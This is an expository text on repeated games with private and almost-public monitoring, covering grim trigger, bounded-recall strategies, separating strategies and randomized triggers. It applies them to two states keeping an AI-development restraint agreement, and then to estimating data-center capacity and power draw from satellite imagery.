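Because the incentives are strict, the prescribed action in each state has an advantage that small doubts cannot eliminate. With public readings, restraint beats racing by 0.24 after a clean reading, and racing beats restraint by 0.13 after an alarm. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, let ν (nu) be the smallest advantage that the prescribed action has in any situation, and choose ε small enough that private monitoring changes the value of any plan by less than ν/3. The gap between two plans then shrinks by less than 2ν/3, so the better plan is still better.

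The argument fails without a margin. If δ is exactly 1/1.9, or about 0.53, a state that has seen a clean reading is indifferent between restraint and racing under public monitoring. The cutoff is then 100 percent, so any chance of a misreading makes the state race.

Full support matters because, as the misreading example showed, the two sides share fewer of their alarms when the common signal seldom gives one. If the common signal never gave a false alarm under mutual restraint, every alarm that interrupted restraint would be a private misreading. Cutting each side's misreading rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would then also cut the chance that the other side shares an alarm from 5 percent to 1 percent.

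Suppose a common signal gives false alarms 10 percent of the time, and each side independently misreads it with probability ε. If ε falls from 5 to 1 percent, the chance that one side sees a false alarm when the other does rises from 66 to 91 percent. Full support means that every signal has a positive probability whatever the two sides do. As ε shrinks, the probability of each reading therefore stays above some minimum while the probability of a mismatch approaches zero.

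If responses depend only on the last L readings, two states whose last L readings match are in the same mode, whatever happened before. Suppose a state is 95 percent sure that any given reading matches its rival's, and the matches are independent. It can be 77 percent sure that the last five readings all matched, but only 36 percent sure about the last twenty. For any fixed L, a small enough ε makes the state as confident as it needs to be. The argument does not give such an ε when old readings never stop mattering, as with grim trigger, the standard example.

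Bounded recall also limits the number of situations a rule can face. If the rule ignores the date and uses only the last L readings, each either clean or an alarm, it can face at most 2^L different records, so one of them must have the smallest margin. With unlimited recall, the margins could all be positive and still shrink toward zero as histories lengthen.

The rule doesn't cover uninterpretable signals, such as a garbled intercept, so Mailath and Morris treat them separately. They first fix an arbitrary behavior for any state that has received such a signal in the last L periods. These signals are so rare that the fixed behavior cannot change what is best after ordinary readings. Mailath and Morris then let each state choose its best response to an uninterpretable signal, given that everyone follows the rule the rest of the time. States can therefore use judgment when a signal is unclear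 without weakening the incentive to follow the rule after ordinary readings.

### Short punishments can have long memories

A fixed-length punishment seems like the natural alternative to permanent punishment. Suppose that after an alarm both states race for exactly two periods, ignoring all readings, and then return to restraint. With public readings and the usual numbers, this is a strict equilibrium and has a payoff of 1.75, higher than that of the last-reading rule, but it does not have bounded recall.

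Suppose state 1 sees an alarm and starts the two-period race, while state 2 sees a clean reading and keeps restraining. From then on, both see only alarms. State 2 starts its race, returns to restraint and starts racing again, each time one period after state 1. Their readings now match, but their actions stay out of step for as long as the alarms continue. A clean reading would bring their actions back into step only if it arrived at the right moment in the cycle.

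Mailath and Morris show that for any machine with K modes, either the last K(K − 1) signals always determine which mode it is in, or no fixed number of signals does. K(K − 1) is the number of ordered pairs of different modes. If two copies of the machine are still in different modes after that many identical signals, some pair of modes must have occurred twice, and repeating the signals between the two occurrences would keep the copies in different modes forever. The two-period race needs three modes, and six alarms in a row do not determine which one the machine is in, so no fixed number of signals is enough.

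The table compares four rules that are strict equilibria with public readings. The payoffs are averages from the start of the game.

| Rule | Payoff | Readings that can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Race for two periods after an alarm, then restrain | 1.75 | All |
| Restrain if the last reading was clean | 1.64 | The last one |
| Restrain if the last two readings were clean | 1.47 | The last two |
| Race forever after the first alarm (grim trigger) | 1.43 | All |

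No rule that makes the two states always act alike can give a payoff above about 1.83 here, because a false alarm follows one period of restraint in ten and each alarm must lower payoffs by at least 0.42 to deter racing. The payoff under the last-reading rule is a further 0.19 lower, which is part of what the states lose by using a response that survives private disagreement.

### How close is close enough

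Mailath and Morris fix the strategy and the discount factor first, then show that some ε is small enough. Their theorem therefore does not establish that one level of agreement between signals supports every rule with bounded recall.

The last-reading rule survives less misreading when δ is higher. At δ = 0.8, it survives misreading rates of up to about 10 percent. At δ = 0.9, with everything else the same, it survives a rate of 4 percent but not 5 percent. A more patient state puts more weight on getting its rival back to restraint, so it needs more confidence that the rival is racing before it will race too. Patience makes states too reluctant to punish here, although it usually helps cooperation in repeated games.

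For this rule, misreading of 1 percent is low enough at any δ from 0.8 upward, so the accuracy requirement does not tighten without limit as players become more patient. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) builds its results on a property that guarantees this, called patient strictness. A strategy is patiently strict if it is an equilibrium for all sufficiently high δ and the margin, measured against the weight of one period's payoff, does not vanish as δ approaches 1. If a strategy lacks this property, ε may have to shrink toward zero as δ rises. Mailath and Olszewski consider this an "undesirable confounding of time preferences with accuracy in the monitoring".

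Whether governments' intelligence is shared enough therefore depends on the response rule it has to support. To judge this, they would have to choose a rule, estimate how much each side values the future, and work out how often their readings can differ before the rule fails. The same satellites and analysts could support a rule that uses one reading but not a rule that uses five.

### How much cooperation short memory allows

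The theorem shows that equilibria with bounded recall survive small disagreements, but it does not establish how many such equilibria there are. In *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, the 1999 working paper behind their 2002 article, Mailath and Morris claimed a folk theorem for signals that are both almost public and almost perfect. The claim needed a strategy with bounded recall for every payoff, but the strategy in their proof did not have bounded recall. They acknowledged the error in 2006 and pointed to a proof of a weaker result in a book by Mailath and Samuelson.

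Mailath and Olszewski repaired the theorem in an article published in 2011. Part of their construction for two players is a policy of restraining if the last L periods were all mutual restraint or all mutual racing, and racing otherwise. In the AI game, L = 1 is enough to sustain restraint for any δ above one half, if both states see each other's actions. A state that breaks the agreement gains 1 today and loses 2 in the next period, when both race. After that period of mutual racing, both restrain again. A state that refuses to race during the punishment gets −1 instead of 0 and triggers another period of punishment.

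This punishment lasts one period and has a one-period memory, unlike the fixed two-period race. The memory can be this short because a signal of each state's actions, unlike a single reading of clean or alarm, can show that the punishment has taken place, so nobody has to remember when it began.

Agreements to take turns are harder to protect. Suppose the two states alternate, with one racing while the other restrains, and a breach is meant to trigger three periods of mutual racing. Mailath and Olszewski show that if the rule depends only on the last three periods, each state has reason during the punishment to make the recent record look like normal alternation. This ends the punishment early and removes its deterrent effect.

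One of their solutions is to set aside announcement periods at fixed dates. In the AI game, both states would hold back on such a date if the agreement was in good order and race if a punishment was under way. A punished state cannot end its punishment by holding back, because its rival will still race. Neither state has to remember anything from before the last announcement. These dates resemble the review conferences of arms-control treaties, except that the states announce through their conduct, which their rivals can misread like any other conduct.

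With these tools, Mailath and Olszewski show that sufficiently patient players can get close to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can force on it. The same strategies work for every discount factor δ above some threshold and for all private monitoring close enough to the benchmark. But the benchmark signal must be nearly always correct, so states would need intelligence that is accurate as well as shared. Mailath and Olszewski also note that the result cannot hold if the players' errors are independent, however rare.

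*How Robust is the Folk Theorem?* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2009) proves a folk theorem for public signals that may often be wrong, using strategies with finite memory, and extends it to private signals that are close to public. In the 2006 draft, play alternates between long regular phases and short communication phases, in which the players use their actions as a code to settle what happens next. One player repeats an action many times, and the others check whether their count of readings passes a threshold to decide whether the message is yes or no. Everyone can then forget how play reached that point.

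The draft's result relies on a construction that few governments would recognize as a policy, in which states race or restrain for stretches of time purely to send messages. The draft also assumes that all players see the same random number each period, and its strategies need memory that grows without limit as δ approaches 1. During communication phases some players must be exactly indifferent between actions, so the strategies have to fit the details of the monitoring. Mailath and Olszewski's strategies do not have to fit those details, which makes them a better model for states that know their readings seldom differ but do not know exactly how they differ.

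### The dispute over finite memory

Cole and Kocherlakota (2001), in *Finite Memory and Imperfect Monitoring*, reached a more pessimistic result about memory. They studied symmetric equilibria in which strategies depend only on the last K public signals. For some parameters, a large enough K supports every payoff that unlimited memory does, but for others no finite K does. Mailath and Olszewski report that in some versions of the prisoners' dilemma, bounded recall supports only one pair of payoffs, although unlimited recall supports more. In the AI game that pair would be 0 each, because racing forever requires no memory and is always an equilibrium.

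The illustrative game shows how limiting memory can undermine cooperation. With q = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, grim trigger is still an equilibrium under public monitoring and gives a payoff of 1.43. The last-reading rule is not an equilibrium, because a state in race mode would return to restraint early to improve the next reading. Under grim trigger, a racing state gains nothing from a clean reading because no later reading can restore cooperation. A rule with bounded recall that ever uses restraint must let enough clean readings restore it. The example shows that one such rule fails, whereas Cole and Kocherlakota showed that every such rule fails for their parameters.

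Hörner and Olszewski reply in the 2009 abstract that the collapse is "an artefact of a further restriction". Their 2006 draft is less definite, attributing the collapse to the requirement that both players always act alike, to signals that do not adequately identify who did what, or to both. If players need not act alike, they can punish a suspected cheat in ways that favor its rival, so a false alarm shifts payoff from one player to the other instead of lowering it for both.

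In the 2006 draft, Hörner and Olszewski's theorem that finite memory is harmless requires at least as many signal values as there are combinations of actions, which means four for two states that can each restrain or race. A joint reading of clean or alarm has only two. It also has the same probability q whichever state races alone, so it cannot identify the offender. The theorem therefore gives no assurance to states with only this kind of evidence.

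A separate verdict on each program, alarm or no alarm, gives four possible combinations. These meet the draft's condition if the two verdicts err independently and an alarm about a program is more likely when that program is racing. Each state would still have to know its rival's verdict on it almost every time.

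## Why permanent punishment fails when signals are only almost public

Grim trigger, the simplest threat of permanent punishment, works in the AI game when both states see the same readings. Let V be its average value while restraint lasts. The value stays at V after a clean reading and falls to 0, the payoff from racing forever, after an alarm. So V = (1 − δ) × 2 + δpV, which gives V = 2(1 − δ) / (1 − δp), or about 1.43 at the usual numbers (p = 0.9, q = 0.3, r = 0.2, δ = 0.8).

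As under the last-reading rule, a state prefers restraint if δ(p − q) times the loss from an alarm exceeds 1 − δ. That loss is now V, and substituting for V gives δ > 1 / (3p − 2q), or about 0.48 here. The probability r does not appear in the condition because readings no longer matter once the race has begun.

When each state has its own copy of the reading, r does affect whether grim trigger is an equilibrium. Mailath and Morris show that it still is when q is below r, if the copies match closely enough, but not when q is above r, however closely they match.

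### A doubt that grows

A state that sees an alarm during mutual restraint starts racing. It is nearly sure that its rival saw the alarm too, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance the rival missed it. In the earlier example, where each side's analysts sometimes misread a common signal, a misreading rate of about 0.1 percent would leave that much doubt. A rival that missed the alarm will keep restraining itself as long as its own readings are clean.

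The first state now sees a clean reading, which has probability q = 0.3 if the rival is restraining and r = 0.2 if the rival is racing. The reading therefore multiplies the odds that the rival is restraining by q/r = 1.5. The rival almost certainly had a clean reading too, so it has almost certainly not changed mode, and the next clean reading multiplies the odds by 1.5 again.

| Clean readings in a row since the alarm | Chance that the rival is still restraining |
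|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 12 | 57% |
| 20 | 97% |

The state can keep racing or return to restraint until the next alarm. If the rival is still restraining, returning is worth 1.43 and racing forever is worth 0.79. If the rival is racing, returning is worth −0.26 and racing is worth 0. Returning is therefore better once the chance that the rival is restraining passes 29 percent, which happens after ten clean readings. Grim trigger requires the state to race anyway, so it is not an equilibrium.

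These figures leave out any misreading after the first one. If analysts keep misreading 0.1 percent of the time, twelve clean readings raise the chance to about 55 percent instead of 57.

Closer agreement only delays the problem. A state with an initial doubt of 0.1 percent passes the cutoff after 15 clean readings, and one with an initial doubt of one in a million passes it after 32. Every such run is possible, so no ε above zero is small enough to prevent the problem. Other histories don't cause it. An alarm during the race removes most of the doubt, because a rival that was still restraining would almost certainly have seen it and begun to race. Clean readings during restraint reassure a state that its rival is restraining too.

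The result depends on q being above r, which is the natural case. A clean reading means that restraint appears kept, so it should be more likely when one state restrains than when neither does. In *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012) study a partnership game with the same structure, in which cooperation by either player makes good outcomes more likely for both. In their example, a good outcome occurs 90 percent of the time if both cooperate, 55 percent if one does and 30 percent if neither does. For q to be below r, the signal would have to respond to something like the gap between the two programs. For example, an agency that watched only for one side pulling ahead would give a clean reading when both states raced at the same speed, but not when only one raced.

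Phelan and Skrzypacz also give a general way to check strategies with finitely many modes. For each mode, they compute the range of beliefs a player could hold about its rival's mode, then test the player's incentives only at the ends of that range. They apply this to a version of the last-reading rule in their partnership game, with 2.5 percent misreading. A player who has just had a good outcome is always 92 to 97 percent sure that its rival is in cooperative mode, and a player who has just had a bad outcome is 4 to 19 percent sure. Under grim trigger in the AI game, a racing state's belief that its rival is still restraining can rise to about 99 percent, even with only 0.1 percent misreading.

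The failure is real but very rare when there are only two possible readings. If the rival is racing, the chance of ten clean readings in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Mailath and Morris considered repairing the strategy by letting the state return to restraint after such a run. They concluded that this one change seems to require others, until the strategy no longer resembles the public one. For example, a racing state whose rival might return to restraint has a new reason to produce clean readings.

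Real intelligence could also raise the chance past the cutoff much faster than a run of clean readings would. A single report that is fifty times as likely if the rival is still restraining itself as if it is not would raise the chance of restraint from 1 percent to 34 percent.

### Readings with more detail

Grim trigger can fail even when q is below r if one state's evidence is more detailed than a plain clean reading or alarm. Take q = 0.2 and r = 0.3, so that a clean reading during a race is evidence that the rival is racing too. Now let state 1 tell two kinds of clean reading apart, perhaps because one comes from an informant and the other from satellite pictures. If state 1 is racing, the probabilities are:

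| State 1's signal | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, from the informant | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Clean, from pictures | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Alarm | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Both kinds of reading translate to "clean", so grim trigger treats them alike. But each informant report doubles the odds that the rival is still restraining itself. Six in a row raise the chance from 1 percent to 39 percent, and with these probabilities State 1 does better to drop its threat once the chance passes 25 percent. If it could not see who had sent the clean reading, it would do better to keep to the threat. Mailath and Morris use an example of this kind to show that the definition of almost-public monitoring puts almost no limit on how much the extra detail can change beliefs.

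When two states each choose between restraint and racing, monitoring is "rich" for a state if, whatever that state did, every reading comes in at least two versions, one likelier if the rival restrained and the other likelier if it raced. With more than two actions, it is enough that some mixture of signals favors one action over every alternative. The degree of richness, ζ (zeta), is larger when the signals distinguish the actions more sharply and are not too rare. The general result requires rich signals for only one of the states.

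### Separating strategies

The second part of the general result concerns the strategy. Roughly, a strategy is separating if some endless sequence of readings would keep two copies of its machine in different modes forever, with the copies acting differently again and again. For a machine with finitely many modes, Mailath and Morris show that this is equivalent to a test on a short, repeatable sequence of readings. The strategy is separating if there are a sequence, a group of at least two modes and a target mode within the group such that:

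- The sequence returns every mode in the group to itself.
- The sequence moves any other mode that could keep occurring at the same time as the target into the group.
- Each of the other modes in the group prescribes a different action from the target's at some point in the sequence, for every player.

Grim trigger passes with a sequence of one clean reading, which leaves a restraining machine restraining and a racing machine racing.

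The theorem covers separating strict perfect public equilibria with finitely many modes. It assumes that every signal translates into a reading and that every combination of readings can occur. For any given level of richness, there is some ε below which none of these strategies is still an equilibrium under private monitoring.

The proof has to overcome a circularity. A state comes to doubt its rival's mode only after a long run of misleading signals. The two sides' readings may diverge during that run, which would make the state lose track of its rival's mode, so ε has to be very small. But a smaller ε also reduces the initial doubt, which then requires a longer run.

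A repeating sequence of signals avoids this circularity, because the number of signals in one round depends on how informative they are, not on the size of the initial doubt. Mailath and Morris choose signals for each step that favor the target mode, then make ε small enough that the rival almost certainly follows the expected path through one round. Each round then multiplies the odds that the rival is in the target mode by at least some fixed factor above 1. The sequence can repeat any number of times, so any initial probability above zero that the rival is in the target mode eventually rises close to 1. If the state's own mode prescribes a different action, the state should then abandon its strategy.

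Bounded recall prevents this separation, because no sequence of readings can keep two copies of the machine in different modes for more than L readings. Some strategies are neither separating nor of bounded recall. Mailath and Morris give one example, which also breaks down under private monitoring, and they know of no strategy with finitely many modes and unbounded recall that survives private monitoring.

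### Testing policies for an AI agreement

The rule "restrain only if the last L readings were clean" has bounded recall, even when it is nearly as harsh as grim trigger. With L = 3, a false alarm starts a race that lasts 155 periods on average, because racing states rarely see three clean readings in a row. The payoff is about 1.44, against 1.43 for grim trigger. Unlike grim trigger, though, this rule survives small disagreements between the states' readings. A racing state that suspects its rival missed the alarm can see at most two clean readings in a row before a third returns it to restraint, so its doubt can grow by a factor of at most about 1.5² = 2.25.

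Suspending the agreement for a fixed term and then returning to it is separating, though it looks milder than permanent punishment. In the two-period race from the previous section, the machine has a restrain mode and one race mode for each period of the term. Three alarms in a row return the machine to whichever mode it started in, and at some point along the way a machine that started in either race mode prescribes a different action from one that started in the restrain mode. The rule therefore fails under rich signals, however closely the two sides' readings match.

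In the AI game, the rule fails even with only two readings. A state that is about to return to restraint might think there is a 1 percent chance that its rival started the clock one period later, and then see only alarms.

- If the two are in step, they restrain together in one period out of three and race together in the other two. Three alarms in a row have probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064.
- If the rival is one period behind, exactly one state races in two of the three periods, and both race in the third. Three alarms in a row have probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.392.

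Each round of three alarms multiplies the odds that the rival is out of step by about 6, so nine alarms raise the chance from 1 percent to about 70 percent. Under the rule, the state now restrains even though its rival is probably still in its punishment term. During that term the rival ignores all readings, so restraint lowers the state's payoff by 0.2 without influencing the rival. The state should race once the chance that the rival is out of step passes about 37 percent.

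Nine alarms in a row have a probability of about 1 in 3,800 even if the two sides are in step, so this problem is far more likely than the run of clean readings that undermines grim trigger. In a model of two firms that set prices secretly, Phelan and Skrzypacz found that one-period price wars are more robust to private monitoring than two-period ones. A one-period suspension is too short for the AI game at δ = 0.8, because it makes a clean reading worth only 0.37 more than an alarm, and deterrence requires 0.42.

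If every suspension ended on a date fixed in advance, both states would know when to resume cooperation. But an alarm just before that date would trigger only a short suspension, so the states would need some other way to deter breaches in the last periods before it.

Another way to soften grim trigger is to wait for a second alarm before punishing. States have reason to want this because, under grim trigger, the first false alarm ends cooperation for good. Patient states care more about the long race that follows, so the payoff from grim trigger falls toward zero as δ approaches 1. Mailath and Morris examined two versions of the second-alarm rule in the 2005 working paper behind their article.

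Under the first strategy, a state races forever after the second alarm it sees. This strategy always fails under almost-public monitoring. After a long run of clean readings, the rival has probably misread one of them as an alarm. With 1 percent misreading, after about 90 clean readings the rival is as likely to have seen exactly one alarm as none, and the odds of one alarm over none keep rising as the run gets longer. The state cannot tell from the rival's conduct, because the rival restrains in either case. When both sides then see an alarm, the state counts it as its first and keeps restraining, but the rival probably counts it as its second and starts racing.

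In the second version, two alarms in a row trigger the race, which is close to a policy of acting only on confirmed evidence. Mailath and Morris show that, when there are only two possible readings, this strategy survives almost-public monitoring only if q is at most r and p(1 − p) is at least q(1 − q). The AI game fails both conditions. Suppose clean readings and alarms alternate, so the state never sees two alarms in a row and keeps restraining. The joint probability of a clean reading and an alarm is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the rival is restraining and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if it is racing. If the state initially puts the probability that its rival is already racing at 1 percent, six such pairs raise it to 62 percent.

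Neither version deters racing at δ = 0.8, even with public readings, so the next table uses δ = 0.95. Every rule in the table is a strict equilibrium under public monitoring.

| Rule | Payoff with public readings | Readings that undermine it when they are private |
|---|---|---|
| Race forever after two alarms in a row | 1.72 | Clean readings and alarms by turns |
| Race for two periods after an alarm, then restrain | 1.69 | Nothing but alarms |
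| Restrain if the last reading was clean | 1.43 | None, if the two sides' readings match closely enough |
| Race forever after the second alarm | 1.14 | A long run of clean readings, then an alarm |
| Race forever after the first alarm | 0.69 | A run of clean readings during the race |

The two rules with the highest payoffs both fail when each side has some private evidence. A government that compared the rules as if both sides saw the same evidence would choose one of these two.

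### Estimates on a continuous scale

Intelligence about a rival's computing power usually arrives as a number with a margin of error, and analysts then have to decide whether it counts as an alarm. Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, shows that this can eliminate cooperation altogether, under three assumptions:

- Connected signals: each state has infinitely many possible signals, and they shade into one another. However one divides them into two groups, some signal in one group leads to almost the same beliefs about the rival as some signal in the other.
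- Finite past: at each date, a state sorts everything it has seen into finitely many categories, and its plans depend only on the category.
- Payoff shocks: in each period, small random events that only the state itself observes make each action slightly more or less attractive to it. Their distribution is smooth, so no single value has positive probability.

In every equilibrium, the players then ignore the past and play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in each period. If the shocks are too small to outweigh the gain of 1 from racing, both states in the AI game race forever. The result holds at every discount factor δ, so greater patience does not help.

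Suppose a state races whenever it estimates that its rival's capacity is above some limit. Two estimates just on either side of the limit lead to nearly the same beliefs about what the rival did and saw, so the expected advantage of racing is nearly the same after both. Yet under this rule the state races after one and holds back after the other, over a whole range of payoff shocks. This could be optimal only if the state were almost indifferent throughout that range, which is impossible because the shocks change how attractive racing is. Moving the limit does not help, because any limit has similar estimates on either side. Disputes about a data center near a megawatt limit have this form.

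The theorem on bounded recall avoids this conclusion because Mailath and Morris could treat borderline estimates as uninterpretable and let each state choose its best response to them. With payoff shocks, the best response to a borderline estimate depends on the exact estimate and the day's shock. The finite-past assumption rules out such a response, because the state must categorize the estimate before it learns the shock. Pęski shows that without this assumption, equilibria in which actions depend on past signals can exist even when signals are connected.

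The timing of the shock therefore matters. Pęski also considers a version in which a state learns its next shock at the same time as its latest signal, so it can weigh the two together. If the signals are varied enough, a state's action can then depend on what it learned in the last period but not on anything older. The original theorem fits a government whose analysts report only "clean" or "alarm" to leaders, who later decide in light of other pressures. The second version fits better if the leaders see the analysts' estimate itself when they weigh those pressures.

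Pęski proves that almost all monitoring with infinitely many signals is connected, in a precise mathematical sense. He also proves that every kind of monitoring, including public monitoring, has connected monitoring arbitrarily close to it. For example, the two states might see the same public reading 99.99 percent of the time and otherwise draw from a sufficiently varied set of private signals. Such monitoring is close to public on average, but not after every signal.

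Real estimates are rounded, so they can take only finitely many values. For this case Pęski proves an approximate version of the theorem, in which a strategy that sorts the past into at most K categories must be almost independent of history. The approximation depends on C, the size of the largest unavoidable gap between the beliefs that neighboring groups of signals produce. C is 0 for connected signals and 1 for public ones. With δ = 0.8, two actions for each of two states, and payoffs no larger than 3, the theorem applies only if C is below about 0.00004. Estimates that moved beliefs in steps of 0.001 would be more than twenty times too coarse. This limit comes from the method of proof, and a sharper proof might cover coarser signals, but at present the theorem covers only very finely graded evidence, not every satellite estimate.

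A joint verdict would avoid the problem. If an inspection body told both states either "within the limit" or "over the limit", their beliefs after one answer would be far from their beliefs after the other, even if the inspectors had started from a continuous measurement.

The theorem also matters little where the one-shot game is not a prisoners' dilemma. Roussel and colleagues found conditions under which each state prefers to pause if the other does. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so states can repeat it every period without threatening punishment.

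### Randomized triggers

These failures all concern strategies that prescribe a definite action after every history. Some economists have rescued trigger strategies by having players randomize. Mailath and Morris (2005) describe an early construction of this kind by Tadashi Sekiguchi, for monitoring that is almost perfect but where the two players' errors are independent. Grim trigger fails there because, as in the earlier example of independent errors, a state does better to ignore the first alarm.

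In Sekiguchi's solution, each state randomly chooses, before play begins, between following grim trigger and always racing. An early alarm is then evidence that the rival chose to race, so racing in response makes sense. A state will randomize only if both choices have the same expected payoff. At δ = 0.8 and with very rare errors, that would require each state to begin by racing with probability 87.5 percent, which leaves little cooperation.

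For patient players, Sekiguchi therefore splits the game into several separate games that the players take in turn. With four games, each comes up every fourth period, so its effective discount factor is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The required probability of starting with a race falls to 28 percent, and the average payoff is about 1.28. As a policy, this would mean four parallel agreements, with each government secretly deciding by lottery whether to keep each one or break it from the start.

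Bhaskar and van Damme (2002), in *Moral hazard and private monitoring*, find that in finitely repeated games whose one-shot version has several equilibria, randomizing can support partial cooperation but cannot come close to full cooperation, even if monitoring is almost perfect. To reach efficiency, the players must also see a public random signal, or "sunspot", at the end of every period and condition their strategies on it. An earlier draft by Bhaskar and van Damme applies the idea to two traders who ship goods that may deteriorate on the way, so the sender does not know what quality arrived and the receiver does not know what quality left. Two governments could easily produce a sunspot, for example with a public lottery, without revealing any intelligence.

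In *Correlated Equilibrium and Private Monitoring*, Ely agrees that grim trigger can fail to be even approximately an equilibrium when monitoring is private, however close it is to perfect. But he considers correlated equilibria, in which a device gives each player a private recommendation linked to the other's. For a class of repeated prisoners' dilemmas with independent errors, he finds correlated equilibria that approach grim trigger as the errors vanish. His device resembles the economist Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, in which two computers confirm each other's messages until one is lost, so neither player knows exactly how far the confirmations got. States would need a trusted mediator, or a communication system with known faults, to serve as the device.

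The main objection to randomized triggers concerns small payoff shocks. A state that randomizes must be exactly indifferent between restraint and racing, so a slight change in its payoff from restraint on a given day would determine its choice. In one-shot games this is harmless, because the shocks themselves can generate the required probabilities. But Mailath and Morris point out that in repeated games a state may have to randomize differently after two histories that give it the same payoffs. They consider this implausible, because the same shocks would lead the state to act the same way after both histories, and its rival would lose the incentive that the difference was meant to provide. They cite work by Bhaskar and van Damme which suggests that such strategies often do not survive the shocks.

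Pęski gives an example in which signals influence behavior despite the shocks, but it needs a one-shot game with more possibilities than the AI game has. Players follow a fixed one-shot equilibrium in odd periods and use the last signals to coordinate in even periods, and they always strictly prefer the action they are supposed to take. Two states in a prisoners' dilemma cannot do this, because racing is the only action they would ever strictly prefer in a single period.

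A modified grim trigger can also survive without randomizing if errors are bounded. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) shows that two firms that each see only a noisy private price can sustain the cartel's output if the range of the noise is not too large. With bounded noise, a big enough breach can produce readings that compliance never would, so the recipient can be sure that something is wrong. The AI game assumes full support, so no reading proves a breach.

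## Data-center construction and power draw as shared signals

Data centers are the part of an AI program that a state would find hardest to conceal. The largest ones for AI can draw more electricity than San Diego uses on average. Analysts find a site, estimate how much power it can use and how much it does use, and then infer which chips are inside and what the chips are doing. Each step adds assumptions. For a restraint agreement, it matters at every step whether separate observers would reach the same conclusion and whether the state that owns the site could predict its rival's conclusion.

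### Finding the site

Most public evidence comes from optical satellite images, which record reflected sunlight. Free images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, and show land clearing and new buildings. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or finer show the individual fans on cooling equipment.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the nonprofit research institute surveys AI data centers. Its analysts look for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Warehouses and factories rarely have all of these. When the analysts learned that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

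Observers would agree almost completely about large sites, because anyone can buy satellite images of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. A site's owner also knows that the images are for sale, so it can assume that its rival has found any large site it did not try to hide.

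*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the draw of 10,000 H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

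The 10 MW figure is based on a single classifier, which detected every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

### How much power the site can use

Almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so observers can use a site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power its owner expects it to need. Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a formula they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They then subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power, the power available to the computing hardware. Epoch AI assumes that total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, is 1.2 times IT power for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon,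 and 1.4 times for others. Two observers' estimates for the same site can therefore differ by these factors if one reports IT power and the other total facility power.

The formula gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. This nearly matches the estimate of about 212 MW from a permit document, which lists the water flow through the towers and allows a standard conversion to cooling capacity.

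Where Epoch AI had another reference value, its estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of that value. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysts had tuned it on the same reference values. According to a further analysis, about 80 percent of IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment produces larger errors. The analysts first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. They had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers.

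Estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, show how closely different kinds of evidence agree. Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power per building, some based on reported figures and others on cooling equipment or chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. However, one team handled all six and could compare them before choosing.

Separate groups have also described the Galaxy campus of the Chinese company Envision in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, the site began operating on 1 November 2026 with 118 MW of IT power. An investigation by Al Jazeera's open-source unit, as reported in Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, put the first phase at about 200 MW and its delivery to customers in late October. The two accounts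 agree on the date, but their power figures differ by a factor of 1.7. If the 200 MW is total facility power, Epoch AI's multipliers would convert its own figure to between 142 and 165 MW, which closes at most about half of the gap. The 200 MW may also be the developer's number rather than a measurement.

Observers' estimates can also differ because they looked at different times. Epoch AI's figure for Abilene was 421 MW until 28 October 2026, when the analysts revised it to 618 MW. On 1 November they raised it to 824 MW as more of the site came into use. Two governments that finished their assessments a week apart could have differed by nearly a factor of two while using the same method.

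A data center's owner knows its true capacity and can apply Epoch AI's published method to the cooling equipment on its own roofs. It cannot apply a rival intelligence service's method, but the cooling equipment limits how far off any competent estimate can be. The owner can therefore predict a rival's estimate of capacity to within perhaps a third in either direction.

### How much power the site draws

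A site seldom uses all the power available to it. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance keep average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

Optical images can show whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia through seven high-resolution images. The analysts judged that Building 1 was operating in June 2025 because some of its cooling fans showed the colored smears that motion leaves in a satellite image. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above Building 1's cooling towers but none above those of Building 4, where a crane was still overhead. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. These signs do not show how many megawatts a building draws.

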